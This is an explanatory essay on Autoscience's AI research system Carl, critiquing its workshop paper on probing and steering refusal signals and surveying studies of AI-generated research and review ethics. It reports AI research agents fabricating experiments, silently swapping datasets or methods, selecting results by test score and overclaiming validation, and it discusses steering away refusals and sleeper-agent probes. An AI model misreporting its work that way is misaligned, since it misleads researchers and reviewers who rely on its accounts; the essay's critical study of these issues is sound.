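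None of the three systems has had a paper accepted at a main conference without its developers editing or selecting it. A later team with a similar achievement did not claim to have done this. It used its system to automate parts of a study on training neural networks, checked and edited the manuscript, and submitted a single paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a main-conference talk. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) credits the paper to human researchers who used the system as a tool.

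## What Carl's full-length paper found

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and refusals usually open with a stock phrase like "I'm sorry". In *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, Carl tested whether a coming refusal is detectable inside the model at the start of the reply.

The abstract on ICLR's page includes two results but not the model, the data, the size of the test or any comparison with simpler methods. Readers can use it to judge whether the idea was new and what the results could show, but not how well Carl carried out the experiment.

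### How the experiment works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes a reply by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. In a chat, the text starts with the user's message and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The first token of that turn is called the first assistant token.

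The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for the token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that the model has computed from the token and the text before it. People cannot read a hidden state directly, but they can train a probe, a simple classifier, to find out whether it contains a particular piece of information. Carl used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds:

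p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a probability p that the model will refuse. For example, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. If p is above 0.5, the probe predicts a refusal.

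To train such a probe, a researcher runs the language model on many prompts, records the hidden states and notes which prompts the model refuses. A program then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe's predictions fit those outcomes as well as possible.

The researcher then tests the probe on held-out prompts, which were not used in training. This step is essential because the probe has so many weights. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a common size, and there are only a few hundred training prompts, some choice of weights will almost always sort every training prompt correctly, even if the outcomes are random. Carl's probe predicted the outcome correctly for 93.1% of the held-out prompts.

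In a second experiment, Carl altered the hidden states at the start of the reply. According to the abstract, this could "decisively flip" the model's decision to refuse.

### How good 93.1% is

The value of the first result depends on how often the model refused. If it refused 90% of the test prompts, a program that always guessed "refuse" would score 90% without using the hidden states. Carl's probe would then have avoided less than a third of that program's errors.

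| Share of test prompts refused (and score for always guessing "refuse") | Errors avoided by the probe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | None: the probe does worse than the guess |

Researchers commonly use similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and if Carl did so, the first row is the closest. With an uneven test set, the errors could also fall mostly on the rarer outcome. For example, if the model refused 900 of 1,000 prompts, the probe would make 69 errors. If all of them were on the 100 prompts that the model answered, the probe would have recognised only 31 of those.

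The uncertainty in the probe's 93.1% accuracy also depends on the number of test prompts. The usual 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for 200 prompts and 1.6 for 1,000. With about 200 prompts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89.6% to 96.6%. If the model refused 90% of them, always guessing "refuse" would score 90%, which is within that range.

Unless 93.1% is an average over several runs, only some test sizes could have produced it. The test could not have had exactly 200 prompts, because 186 correct predictions make 93.0% and 187 make 93.5%. It could have had 1,000 prompts, or only 29. With 29 prompts, the probe would have got 27 right, and the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 99%.

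The abstract ends with the hope that such findings will lead to safer and more dependable systems. For that purpose, a probe would have to work on ordinary traffic, where refusals are rare. If a model refused 100 of 10,000 requests, and the probe were right 93.1% of the time for both refusals and answers, it would catch 93 of the refusals but also flag 683 requests the model goes on to answer. Only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

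### What the probe may be detecting

One aim of the paper was to find out whether refusals come from surface cues or from a deeper representation of the request. A probe can be accurate just by picking up on individual words, so high accuracy alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

For example, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts at different points in the training of OLMo, an open language model. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes scored about 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The likely explanation, according to the post, is that a few telltale words distinguish the two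 sets of prompts, and even a random network preserves enough information about its input words for a probe to detect them.

A better test would include prompts with misleading wording. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, lists an ICLR 2025 paper on false refusals that uses the example "how do I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question that looks a little like a dangerous one. If Carl's probe could predict which of these questions the model would refuse, that would be some evidence that it detects more than particular words.

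Even a probe that detects more than a prompt's wording may not be detecting refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in their NeurIPS 2025 poster, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that hidden states for refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones form separate clusters, which could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. They conclude that models encode the two separately. On ordinary test prompts, where the model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything else, a probe can score well by detecting either one. Telling them apart requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

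The word "alignment" in Carl's title raises a similar issue, because a signal that predicts refusals need not come from alignment training. Developers usually add this training after a model has learned to predict text, to make it behave as they intend. *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test with 100 harmful instructions in which models without this training also refused some requests. Running the same probe on a model before and after the training would help show how much of the signal the training adds.

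### Predicting the first word

The probe's task may also have been easier than it sounds, depending on how Carl counted refusals. Researchers often search replies for stock phrases. *Base LLMs refuse too*, for instance, counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". If Carl used a similar rule, the label depended largely on the reply's opening words, and the probe's input was the hidden state at the first of them.

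In the last layer, this would be almost circular. To choose the next token, the model gives each candidate t a score u_t·h, where u_t is a fixed list of numbers for that token and h is the final hidden state after some rescaling. Suppose that refusals always start with "I" and other replies with "Sure". Considering only those two tokens, the probability of a refusal is

p("I") = σ((u_I − u_Sure)·h)

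This is the formula for Carl's probe, with w = u_I − u_Sure and b = 0. The model's own output therefore works as a refusal probe without training. Predicting refusals from an earlier layer would be more informative, but the abstract does not specify the layer.

The paper also leaves unclear whether Carl recorded the hidden state that produces the first word of the reply or the one the model computes after writing that word. In the second case, the probe could simply be detecting that the reply began with "Sorry".

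An obvious baseline is to predict refusals from the first token's probabilities, without using hidden states. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) found that this method predicts refusals accurately. That paper appeared about six months after the conference, so Carl could not have cited it, but Carl could have run the comparison. Without it, the 93.1% does not show that hidden states add anything to what the model's output already reveals.

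### Whether the interventions show a cause

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses, so even a perfect probe would not show that the model relies on the signal. The paper tests this the right way, by changing the hidden state and observing the reply, which makes it better than a paper with only a probe.

The abstract omits the numbers needed to judge how convincing the result is. These include how often the change turned refusals into answers, how often it turned answers into refusals, and what happened when Carl made a random change of the same size. The comparison with a random change matters because almost any large disturbance will alter what a model writes.

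If a disturbance makes the model produce gibberish, a phrase search counts the reply as a successful flip because it contains no stock refusal phrase. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched replies for refusal phrases but also had Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, check them for harmful content, which helps with this problem. The phrase search would count gibberish as "not a refusal", but Llama Guard 2 would normally rate it "safe" and would rate a reply unsafe if the model had really switched from refusing to complying with a harmful request.

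### How new the result was

The formation of refusals was already an active research topic in 2024, although the abstract describes it as underexplored. About a year before Carl's paper, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful instructions, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. One of the tests used 100 harmful instructions.

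The focus on the start of the reply also had a precedent. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a model's replies. Their finding could also explain why changing the first token has such a large effect, since a model tends to continue a reply the way it started.

Anthropic had already used simple linear probes to predict a model's behaviour before the model wrote anything. The models were "sleeper agents", trained to behave well until a certain cue appears. Applied to the last token of the prompt, the probes identified the prompts that would trigger bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. One probe was based on a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is helpful. The probes' success at the last prompt token also casts doubt on Carl's plan to pinpoint when the refusal signal emerges by examining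 the first assistant token. If the signal is already present at the end of the prompt, a probe at the first assistant token detects it after it has emerged, so Carl would have had to compare several positions.

Some related work came too late for Carl to build on. In February 2025, at about the time workshop submissions were due, the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarised research showing that refusal involves several dimensions, which form "concept cones", rather than a single direction.

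The paper's remaining contribution is measuring the accuracy of a logistic regression probe at the first assistant token and intervening at the same point. No earlier work mentioned here reports exactly that combination, but anyone who knew the 2024 results would have expected both experiments to succeed.

### What later research found

Later studies have complicated the idea of a single refusal signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes four distinct directions, each producing a different style of refusal. A yes-or-no probe like Carl's puts them all in one category.

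Other work supports Carl's general finding that the start of a reply contains a strong signal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In models from the GPT-OSS, Phi, OLMo and Qwen families, they used the hidden state of the first token, before nearly all of the reasoning, to predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Many people had expected the reasoning to make models safer by letting them check a planned answer against their safety principles.

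The study by Ri and colleagues makes Carl's first result more believable, although it doesn't replicate Carl's experiment and an AUROC can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 93.1%. It also shows how to learn more from the same kind of measurement, by using it to test a common belief about reasoning and safety that could have turned out to be right.

Probes have also become more useful in practice. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (January 2026), combining them with other classifiers can make monitoring models for misuse much cheaper and reduce errors. Carl had picked a productive area, though these systems detect misuse rather than predict whether a model will refuse.

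### The paper as a workshop contribution

Carl's topic was popular at ICLR 2025. The posters in the *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* programme include work on how a training method changes the representation of refusal, on whether models understand the safety of their inputs, and on how reliably models can be steered through their hidden states. Carl's paper is not on that list, so a different workshop presumably accepted it.

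The paper is a plausible, modest contribution for a workshop, where unfinished work is welcome. It applies a standard method to a question that others had largely answered, and adds a causal test that many quick probing studies omit. A supervisor would probably be satisfied with it as a student's first project if the full text includes the class balance, a first-token baseline and a random control for the interventions. Without these, the abstract's claim that initial hidden states play a "decisive role" goes well beyond the evidence.

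## Whether passing review shows that the research is sound

One could argue that Carl's papers are probably sound because reviewers accepted them and reviewers mostly accept sound work. This argument would be useful if it were reliable, since few readers can judge a machine-learning paper for themselves.

It is roughly true that Carl's papers passed peer review, although Sakana AI reported that organisers accepted Carl's short papers against the average reviewer's advice. It is doubtful that passing review shows research is sound, even for papers by people, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments. According to AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, experts in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge could not reproduce over a third of the papers, even with the code and data. Some of those papers may still have been right, since missing software or poor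 documentation can also make a result hard to reproduce.

The second premise also depends on what people submit. Suppose a workshop's reviewers accept 75% of sound papers and 50% of unsound ones, and a share s of the submissions is sound. The probability that an accepted paper is sound is then

0.75s / (0.75s + 0.5(1 − s))

Suppose a workshop's reviewers accept 75% of sound papers and 50% of unsound ones. If 80% of submissions are sound, the workshop accepts 70% of all submissions, and 86% of the accepted papers are sound. If only 30% of an AI system's papers are sound, the same reviewers would accept 58% of the system's papers, and only 39% of those accepted would be sound.

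A share that low is realistic for some systems. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ran hundreds of automated experiments and returned 19 discoveries. After external review, code review and attempts at replication, evaluators judged six of the 19 to be at least minimally sound and incrementally novel. More than six may have been sound, since those six also had to be novel.

"Sound" can also mean correct, new or important. A paper can be correct without being new, and it can be both without being important. Acceptance might be evidence of any of these properties, but it is better evidence of some than of others.

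### Tests with planted traps

The most detailed test of correctness is *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University. They tested Sakana's The AI Scientist-v2, which produced the workshop paper, and Agent Laboratory, a research assistant from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University. They did not test Carl, which they list as a closed system.

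The researchers looked for four pitfalls:

- choosing convenient benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods
- letting test data leak into training
- choosing flattering measures of success
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test results

The researchers invented a new task, since a system might do well on an existing one because its language model had read about it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The AI scientist has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

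To test for leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with only about 80% or 70% of them. A much higher score would mean something had gone wrong, such as training on the test data. Each system completed 20 runs.

The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, and 80.3% in a fifth, where the ceiling was 80%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, reporting 71% where the ceiling was 70%. The researchers found that the systems had used only part of the supplied data or had generated their own, and they found no leakage in any of these runs. Newly generated data would not contain the reversed labels, which would explain the perfect scores.

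Changing the dataset can be legitimate if the paper mentions it. The researchers found that Agent Laboratory had changed the dataset in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The AI Scientist-v2's papers also sometimes omitted such changes. Readers of those papers would have thought the results came from the original data.

Results that look plausible are in some ways more worrying. In one of its two runs with changed data, Agent Laboratory used synthetic data and reported 66%, which is below the ceiling of 70%. That number doesn't look suspicious, so the researchers had to look beyond it to find the problem. In ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling, so even 97% could look like a very good result.

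### Benchmarks, measures and selection

In the benchmark test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy datasets when the list included the best earlier score for each, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were missing.

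For the third pitfall, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in item i, and rᵢ is 1 if the program classified the item correctly and 0 if not. The other measure does the same with colours. The researchers then mislabelled some test items so that one measure looked worse than the other.

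Neither system consistently chose the more flattering measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. The AI Scientist-v2 used other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs. These choices are careless, but they don't systematically exaggerate the results.

The fourth test found a more serious bias. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a method, and a test set, which they should use only once, at the end. If they choose among many versions by test score, luck inflates the result. For example, suppose 20 methods each have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test with 1,000 items, the highest score will typically be nearly 73%.

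The researchers gave each system's selection step five experiments, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment.

| Experiment chosen, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist-v2 |
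|---|---|---|
| Best, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst, original test scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems' choices depended on the test scores, and The AI Scientist-v2's depended on them heavily. Much of the fault lies in the design, because the developers gave the selection step access to those scores.

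The same bias could affect the 93.1% in Carl's full-length paper. Language models often have dozens of layers. If Carl trained a probe on each layer and reported the best accuracy on held-out prompts, the figure would be somewhat too high. The abstract does not rule this out.

### What reviewers can detect

To test whether a reader could detect these pitfalls, the researchers built an automated auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them with the flaw, and planted some of the rarer flaws by hand. The auditor judged every project twice, first from the finished paper alone and then from the paper, the code and the logs, which record the steps the system took.

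| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Unflawed projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost useless to the auditor. If reviewers can't see a flaw, they accept papers with and without it at the same rate. In the calculation above, an accepted paper would then be no more likely to be sound than a submitted one.

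Human experts might do better with the paper alone, but the study did not test them. Even with the logs and code, the auditor would be unreliable on its own. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, only about 22% of the auditor's flags would be correct. It could still help organisers decide which papers an expert should examine.

Shah told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs and code of AI-generated research. Agents4Science listed the result of an automated code audit alongside its reviews. A NeurIPS 2026 workshop requires authors in its track for AI-led research to provide logs, code and prompts. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes an audit that runs four integrity checks on the output of The AI Scientist-v2 and several newer systems.

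Such audits cannot show how many papers people chose from, however, because the logs of a submitted project do not cover the projects that its developers dropped. A venue would have to ask for that number separately.

### Errors that developers found

Developers can compare their systems' papers with the code and results, and some have published what they found. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a machine-learning paper with little human help, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

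In one experiment, the training program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and Claude Code then replaced the planned method with a simpler one. The test was also too easy to show whether the new method was better than the baseline, the standard method used for comparison, because both avoided almost every failure.

In another attempt, the code gave the learning algorithm zeros instead of the real rewards, so an essential part of the algorithm had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, but the system still reported that the experiment had validated the hypothesis. In the third failure, Claude Code kept returning to an outdated software library despite instructions to use another.

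Agents4Science accepted the paper from the fourth attempt, and its code passed the conference's audit. The original idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by measuring how much the model's answers vary. The method missed at least 85% of them, so the system turned the project into a study of why the method failed. This was a reasonable scientific response, but people had to point out meaningless outputs and statistical problems, and they toned down exaggerated claims in the text.

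The reviewers therefore saw one project out of four, after people had dealt with some of its worst faults. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four ideas are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) examined a more limited system called Jr. AI Scientist, which starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. They generated 18 papers, chose the three that seemed best and compared them with the actual code and results.

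No references to non-existent papers and no leakage of test data were found. But the papers cited irrelevant work and drew conclusions that their figures did not support. They also described supplementary experiments that never took place, although the instructions explicitly prohibited inventing experiments. One paper described a processing step that the final program did not use.

During development, feedback from an automated reviewer made fabrication worse. When the feedback included a request for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made up the results, and the review score went up. The developers reduced the problem by giving the agent clearer summaries of the real experiments, but they could not eliminate it.

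Some of the code also produced false improvements. One task was to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. Test programs in this field usually load the two groups in separate batches. Jr. AI Scientist wrote code that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Because every batch contained only one group, the adjustment depended on the answer the program was supposed to find. An expert would recognise the mistake in the code, but a table of results would only show that the new method had done better.

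The papers with the highest review scores were not always the most accurate. For one of the three original papers, Miyai and colleagues chose a follow-up that an AI reviewer had scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50. The higher-scoring follow-ups contained more false numbers and claims.

### Autoscience's checks

Autoscience had the same kind of access to Carl's code and results. In addition to the code review, the reruns and the hackathon with outside researchers, AI News reported checks for plagiarism and correct citations. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports that human experts had to approve Carl's output before the experiments, before the writing and after the writing.

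This is the best reply to the studies above. Someone who reads the code carefully should notice if a program has generated its own data or picks the experiment with the best test score. Rerunning the experiments should expose invented results if someone compares every number in the paper with the new output. If Autoscience did all this well, its checks are much better evidence that the papers are correct than the workshops' decisions are.

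But rerunning a flawed program usually gives the same flawed result, and no number of reruns would reveal the image-recognition mistake. The person reading the code has to know the field well enough to see why a step is wrong.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The AI News article does not give the names or number of the hackathon participants, how long they had, or which papers they examined. It also mentions no errors that they or the staff found. A list of corrected errors would have made the account more convincing, since the other developers who looked closely found many errors.

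Anyone can compare the claims in Carl's full-length paper with earlier research, and Sakana pointed to published reviews of two of the short papers. If the full text specifies the model and prompts, other researchers could repeat the main experiment, which uses a simple and cheap method. A similar accuracy would support Carl's result, but it would not show how many other experiments Carl ran or whether the staff repaired any of them.

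Autoscience's chief executive, Cowan, does not seem to think peer review can replace such checks. He told Buntz that human reviewers often lack the time to reproduce results and that he had not yet seen a fully automated review system he trusted.

### Novelty

A reviewer can recognise an old idea only by knowing or finding the earlier work. This is difficult when a paper describes a known method in new words, as Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, a study of AI-generated research.

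They asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents and assume that each might contain plagiarism. Thirty-six were new research proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that developers had made public, including ten papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method was an uncredited mixture of two or three earlier works.

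Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to check these cases. The authors confirmed 12, or 24% of the 50 documents. Another six documents had scores of 4 or 5, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier papers' authors. Including these six raises the figure to 36%.

The checking was important because source authors upheld only two-thirds of the accusations they considered, lowering the scores of six other documents below 4. Some of the six accusations that remain unconfirmed are probably wrong too. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the confirmed rate runs from about 14% to 37%.

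One of the confirmed cases was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is. It used the term "resonance graph" for a central part of its method, which an earlier paper had described with the standard term "weighted adjacency matrix". The rest of the method also closely matched the earlier paper's. The proposal came from a previous study in which experts had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. Those experts were judging novelty and feasibility in general, and none had identified the earlier paper as the source.

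Software didn't reliably detect plagiarism. The system that generated the proposals had its own plagiarism check, which removed only about 1% of them. The researchers also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original to compare, but only 51% when it had to find the original through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it was tested on.

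The study's main weakness is that it didn't compare the AI-generated documents with human-written ones. Experts given the same instructions might also find uncredited borrowing in people's proposals, and being told to expect plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. Most of the documents were only proposals, and the experiments in a complete study might have added something new. The results show that reviewers can easily miss borrowed ideas in AI-generated work, but they don't show that such work is less original than human work.

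Cowan told Undark that the standards built into Carl include preventing plagiarism and false attribution. How well the checks work depends on whether they find the relevant earlier papers. Carl's full-length paper is close to the 2024 research on refusal, so it would probably score about a 3 on the study's scale, meaning substantial overlap with earlier methods without an exact match.

### Wording and review scores

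New wording can hide an old idea from reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can also raise a paper's score without new experiments. They gave a language model each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, along with an AI-written review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper, at a cost of about $0.25 each. AI reviewers, sometimes running on the same model that did the rewriting, then scored both versions.

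The researchers tried 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. On average, rewriting raised the score by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Most changes were stylistic, such as more cautious phrasing and words like "robust". The more substantial edits often added interpretations that the results did not support.

This is only indirect evidence about Carl, because no people reviewed the rewritten papers, while Carl's reviewers were human as far as anyone has reported. AI and human scores for the same papers were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.15, so one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. An edit that appeals to an AI reviewer might make no difference to a person, or might even annoy them.

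The finding matters more if reviewers use AI themselves. Baumann and colleagues report that a detection program classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. The share among the early 2025 workshop reviews is unknown. Autoscience's staff polished the language of Carl's first paper, but nobody has tested whether this affected the paper's reviews.

### Importance

Acceptance is weakest as evidence of importance. Workshops accept small and unfinished studies, and ICLR's earlier criteria for tiny papers did not require significance. Even at the most selective conferences, reviewers predict influence poorly. Baumann and colleagues cite a retrospective study of NeurIPS that found no correlation between accepted papers' review scores and their later citations. That study could not compare accepted papers with the much weaker ones that reviewers rejected, so it may understate how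 well reviewers can predict influence.

Important results are also rare among the ideas that AI systems produce. Miyai and colleagues mention the DeepScientist system, whose developers reported that about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations, or 0.4%. Miyai and colleagues' own system succeeded with roughly one idea in ten, but its goal was only to improve on an existing method. The Agents4Science conference rejected earlier versions of its papers. The AI reviewers called the work technically sound but criticised the small improvements and limited novelty.

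Other researchers using the results would be better evidence that Carl's papers are important. Undark's article, published nine months after the conference, does not mention any research that builds on them.

### The age of the models

All these studies tested models older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. The plagiarism study relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic marked that model for retirement in August 2025, so Shah and his colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini in The AI Scientist-v2. Miyai and colleagues criticised that study for covering only early systems without modern coding agents. Their own system used a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 but still described experiments it had never run. Of these studies, the rewriting study used the newest models, including GPT-5.4.

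Newer systems may make fewer of these errors, although tests in 2026 still found AI struggling with open-ended research. Older models are more relevant for judging Carl, because its workshop papers date from early 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4. Later progress in AI is therefore no reason to trust those papers more.

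## Who should be told, and who can be an author

Undark's account of Carl opens by noting that the reviewers did not know they were reading an AI system's work. In double-blind review, reviewers never know who wrote a paper, so this doesn't by itself show that Autoscience deceived them. Whether Autoscience treated anyone badly depends on what else it told people, and which people it told.

Blinding, disclosure and consent are easy to confuse. Blinding hides the author's identity from the reviewers so that they judge only the text. Disclosure means stating that an AI system did the work. Consent means that the people whose time and judgement a test relies on have agreed to take part, or at least had a chance to refuse. A blinded review can still include disclosure and consent, as Sakana AI showed at the same conference.

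### Sakana's protocol

Before submitting anything, Sakana's team obtained permission from ICLR's leadership, the organisers of the ICBINB workshop and the University of British Columbia's ethics board. Such boards examine research on human subjects, who in this case were presumably the reviewers.

The ICBINB workshop then announced in its *reviewer guidelines* that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that ICLR's workshop chairs had approved the experiment. Reviewers who did not want to review such a paper could email the organisers by 11 February 2025 to have papers reassigned. Reviews were due on 28 February.

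The guidelines described getting an AI-generated paper as possible but unlikely. For a reviewer with one randomly assigned paper, the chance was 3 in 43, or 7%. For a reviewer with three papers, it was

1 − (40/43 × 39/42 × 38/41) ≈ 20%

The reviewers therefore knew the odds, but not which papers came from the AI system.

Sakana and the organisers also agreed in advance to limit the number of papers to three, to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and that Sakana would withdraw all of them whatever the outcome. Lu and colleagues explain that they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. The papers stayed off OpenReview's public pages, but Sakana published them with its own critical reviews.

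Asking for consent made the test a little less realistic. Reviewers who disliked AI-generated papers could opt out, which may have left a more lenient group. Those who stayed may have read every paper with more suspicion, including the 40 written by people. These effects would push scores in opposite directions, and nobody measured either. Because the organisers knew about the experiment, they also skipped the meta-review, which Autoscience later counted in Carl's favour. A future test could avoid this problem by telling the conference's chairs, but not the workshop's organisers, which papers were AI-generated.

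### What Autoscience told the organisers

It is not publicly known whether Autoscience told ICLR or the workshops' organisers about Carl before submitting. AI News, Buntz and Undark do not address the question. Scientific American reports that the organisers gave permission for Sakana's papers, but does not say whether they did for Autoscience's. Undark says the reviewers did not know, which could still be true if they had received a general warning like ICBINB's, but none of these articles mentions one.

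The indirect evidence on whether Autoscience asked the organisers for permission is mixed. Autoscience said it withdrew Carl's papers to avoid controversy while organisers worked out rules. If it already had their agreement, it would have had less to fear and would probably have mentioned the agreement. On the other hand, when Sakana AI listed the differences between its experiment and Autoscience's, it mentioned the human-written passages and the easier track but not permission, which would have been an obvious point in its own favour. Sakana may not have known whether Autoscience had asked. It seems more likely that Autoscience did not ask, but one statement from an organiser could overturn that conclusion.

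If Autoscience didn't ask permission, it probably broke no explicit rule. A passage in the ICBINB workshop's guidelines, adapted from ICLR's general guidelines for 2025, let authors use language models as a "general-purpose assist tool" and made them fully responsible for the content. A language model could not be an author. The passage did not require authors to disclose that they had used a model. If Carl's workshops followed the same rules, Autoscience had to list people as the authors. A system that does most of the research is arguably more than an assist tool, but the guidelines did not define the term.

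ICLR's Code of Ethics also applied to the workshops. ICLR later based its disclosure rule on the code's principle that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged". If the code already contained those words in early 2025, Autoscience arguably had to acknowledge Carl at some point. But authors usually leave acknowledgements out of an anonymous manuscript and add them after acceptance, so the company could have complied without telling the reviewers about Carl.

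### Whether it should have asked

Whatever the rules required, one objection to Autoscience's conduct is that reviewers volunteer their time for the sake of science, so the company should have asked them before using that time to test a product.

Reviewers in machine learning are only partly volunteers. For 2026, ICML, another of the field's leading conferences, required every submission to have at least one author who would review other papers, unless none was qualified or available. Authors with four or more submissions also had to review, and those who neglected the duty risked having their own papers rejected. That arrangement is closer to an exchange than a gift, though workshops rely more on goodwill, and ICBINB thanked its reviewers for agreeing to serve. The objection also applies if reviewing is an exchange, because a company that submits papers should then contribute reviews in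 return. The press coverage does not report whether anyone at Autoscience did.

Reviewing Carl's four papers took little time, about 24 hours in total if each had three reviewers who spent two hours on it. The greater concern is that many companies could submit AI-written papers. The AI Scientist can write a paper cheaply, but reviewing it would take six hours of experts' time on the same assumptions. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse" for an already strained review system.

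Autoscience's own statements support the claim that it was testing a product. Cowan described the first acceptances to Buntz as "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible". A year later, the claim to have built the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research reappeared in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026). But Cowan also said that putting the papers through review contributed to the scientific community, and wanting credibility is not a misuse of peer review, just as a student does nothing wrong by submitting a paper in the hope of getting a job. ICLR's post on its 2027 policies lists signalling credibility to non-experts and informing job and grant decisions among the purposes of review.

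A conference normally gets a paper in return for its reviewers' work, but Autoscience withdrew the short papers, so the workshops got little. According to Sakana AI, Autoscience did publish a technical report and the reviews of two papers, which gave other researchers something to learn from.

Even if both premises are true, the company did not necessarily have to ask permission. Authors do not normally need it to submit a paper, and companies submit papers to these conferences all the time. Asking becomes important when the reviewers are being tested. That seems to be the case here, because the result Autoscience announced was the reviewers' and organisers' verdict. The press covered the March acceptances without describing what the papers had found.

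Asking first was also practical, since Sakana made the same request of ICLR that season and ICLR agreed. Autoscience should therefore have told the organisers. Doing so would have taken little effort, and the organisers could have decided on the reviewers' behalf how much to reveal. It is less clear that every reviewer had a right to know in advance, since a warning can change how people review.

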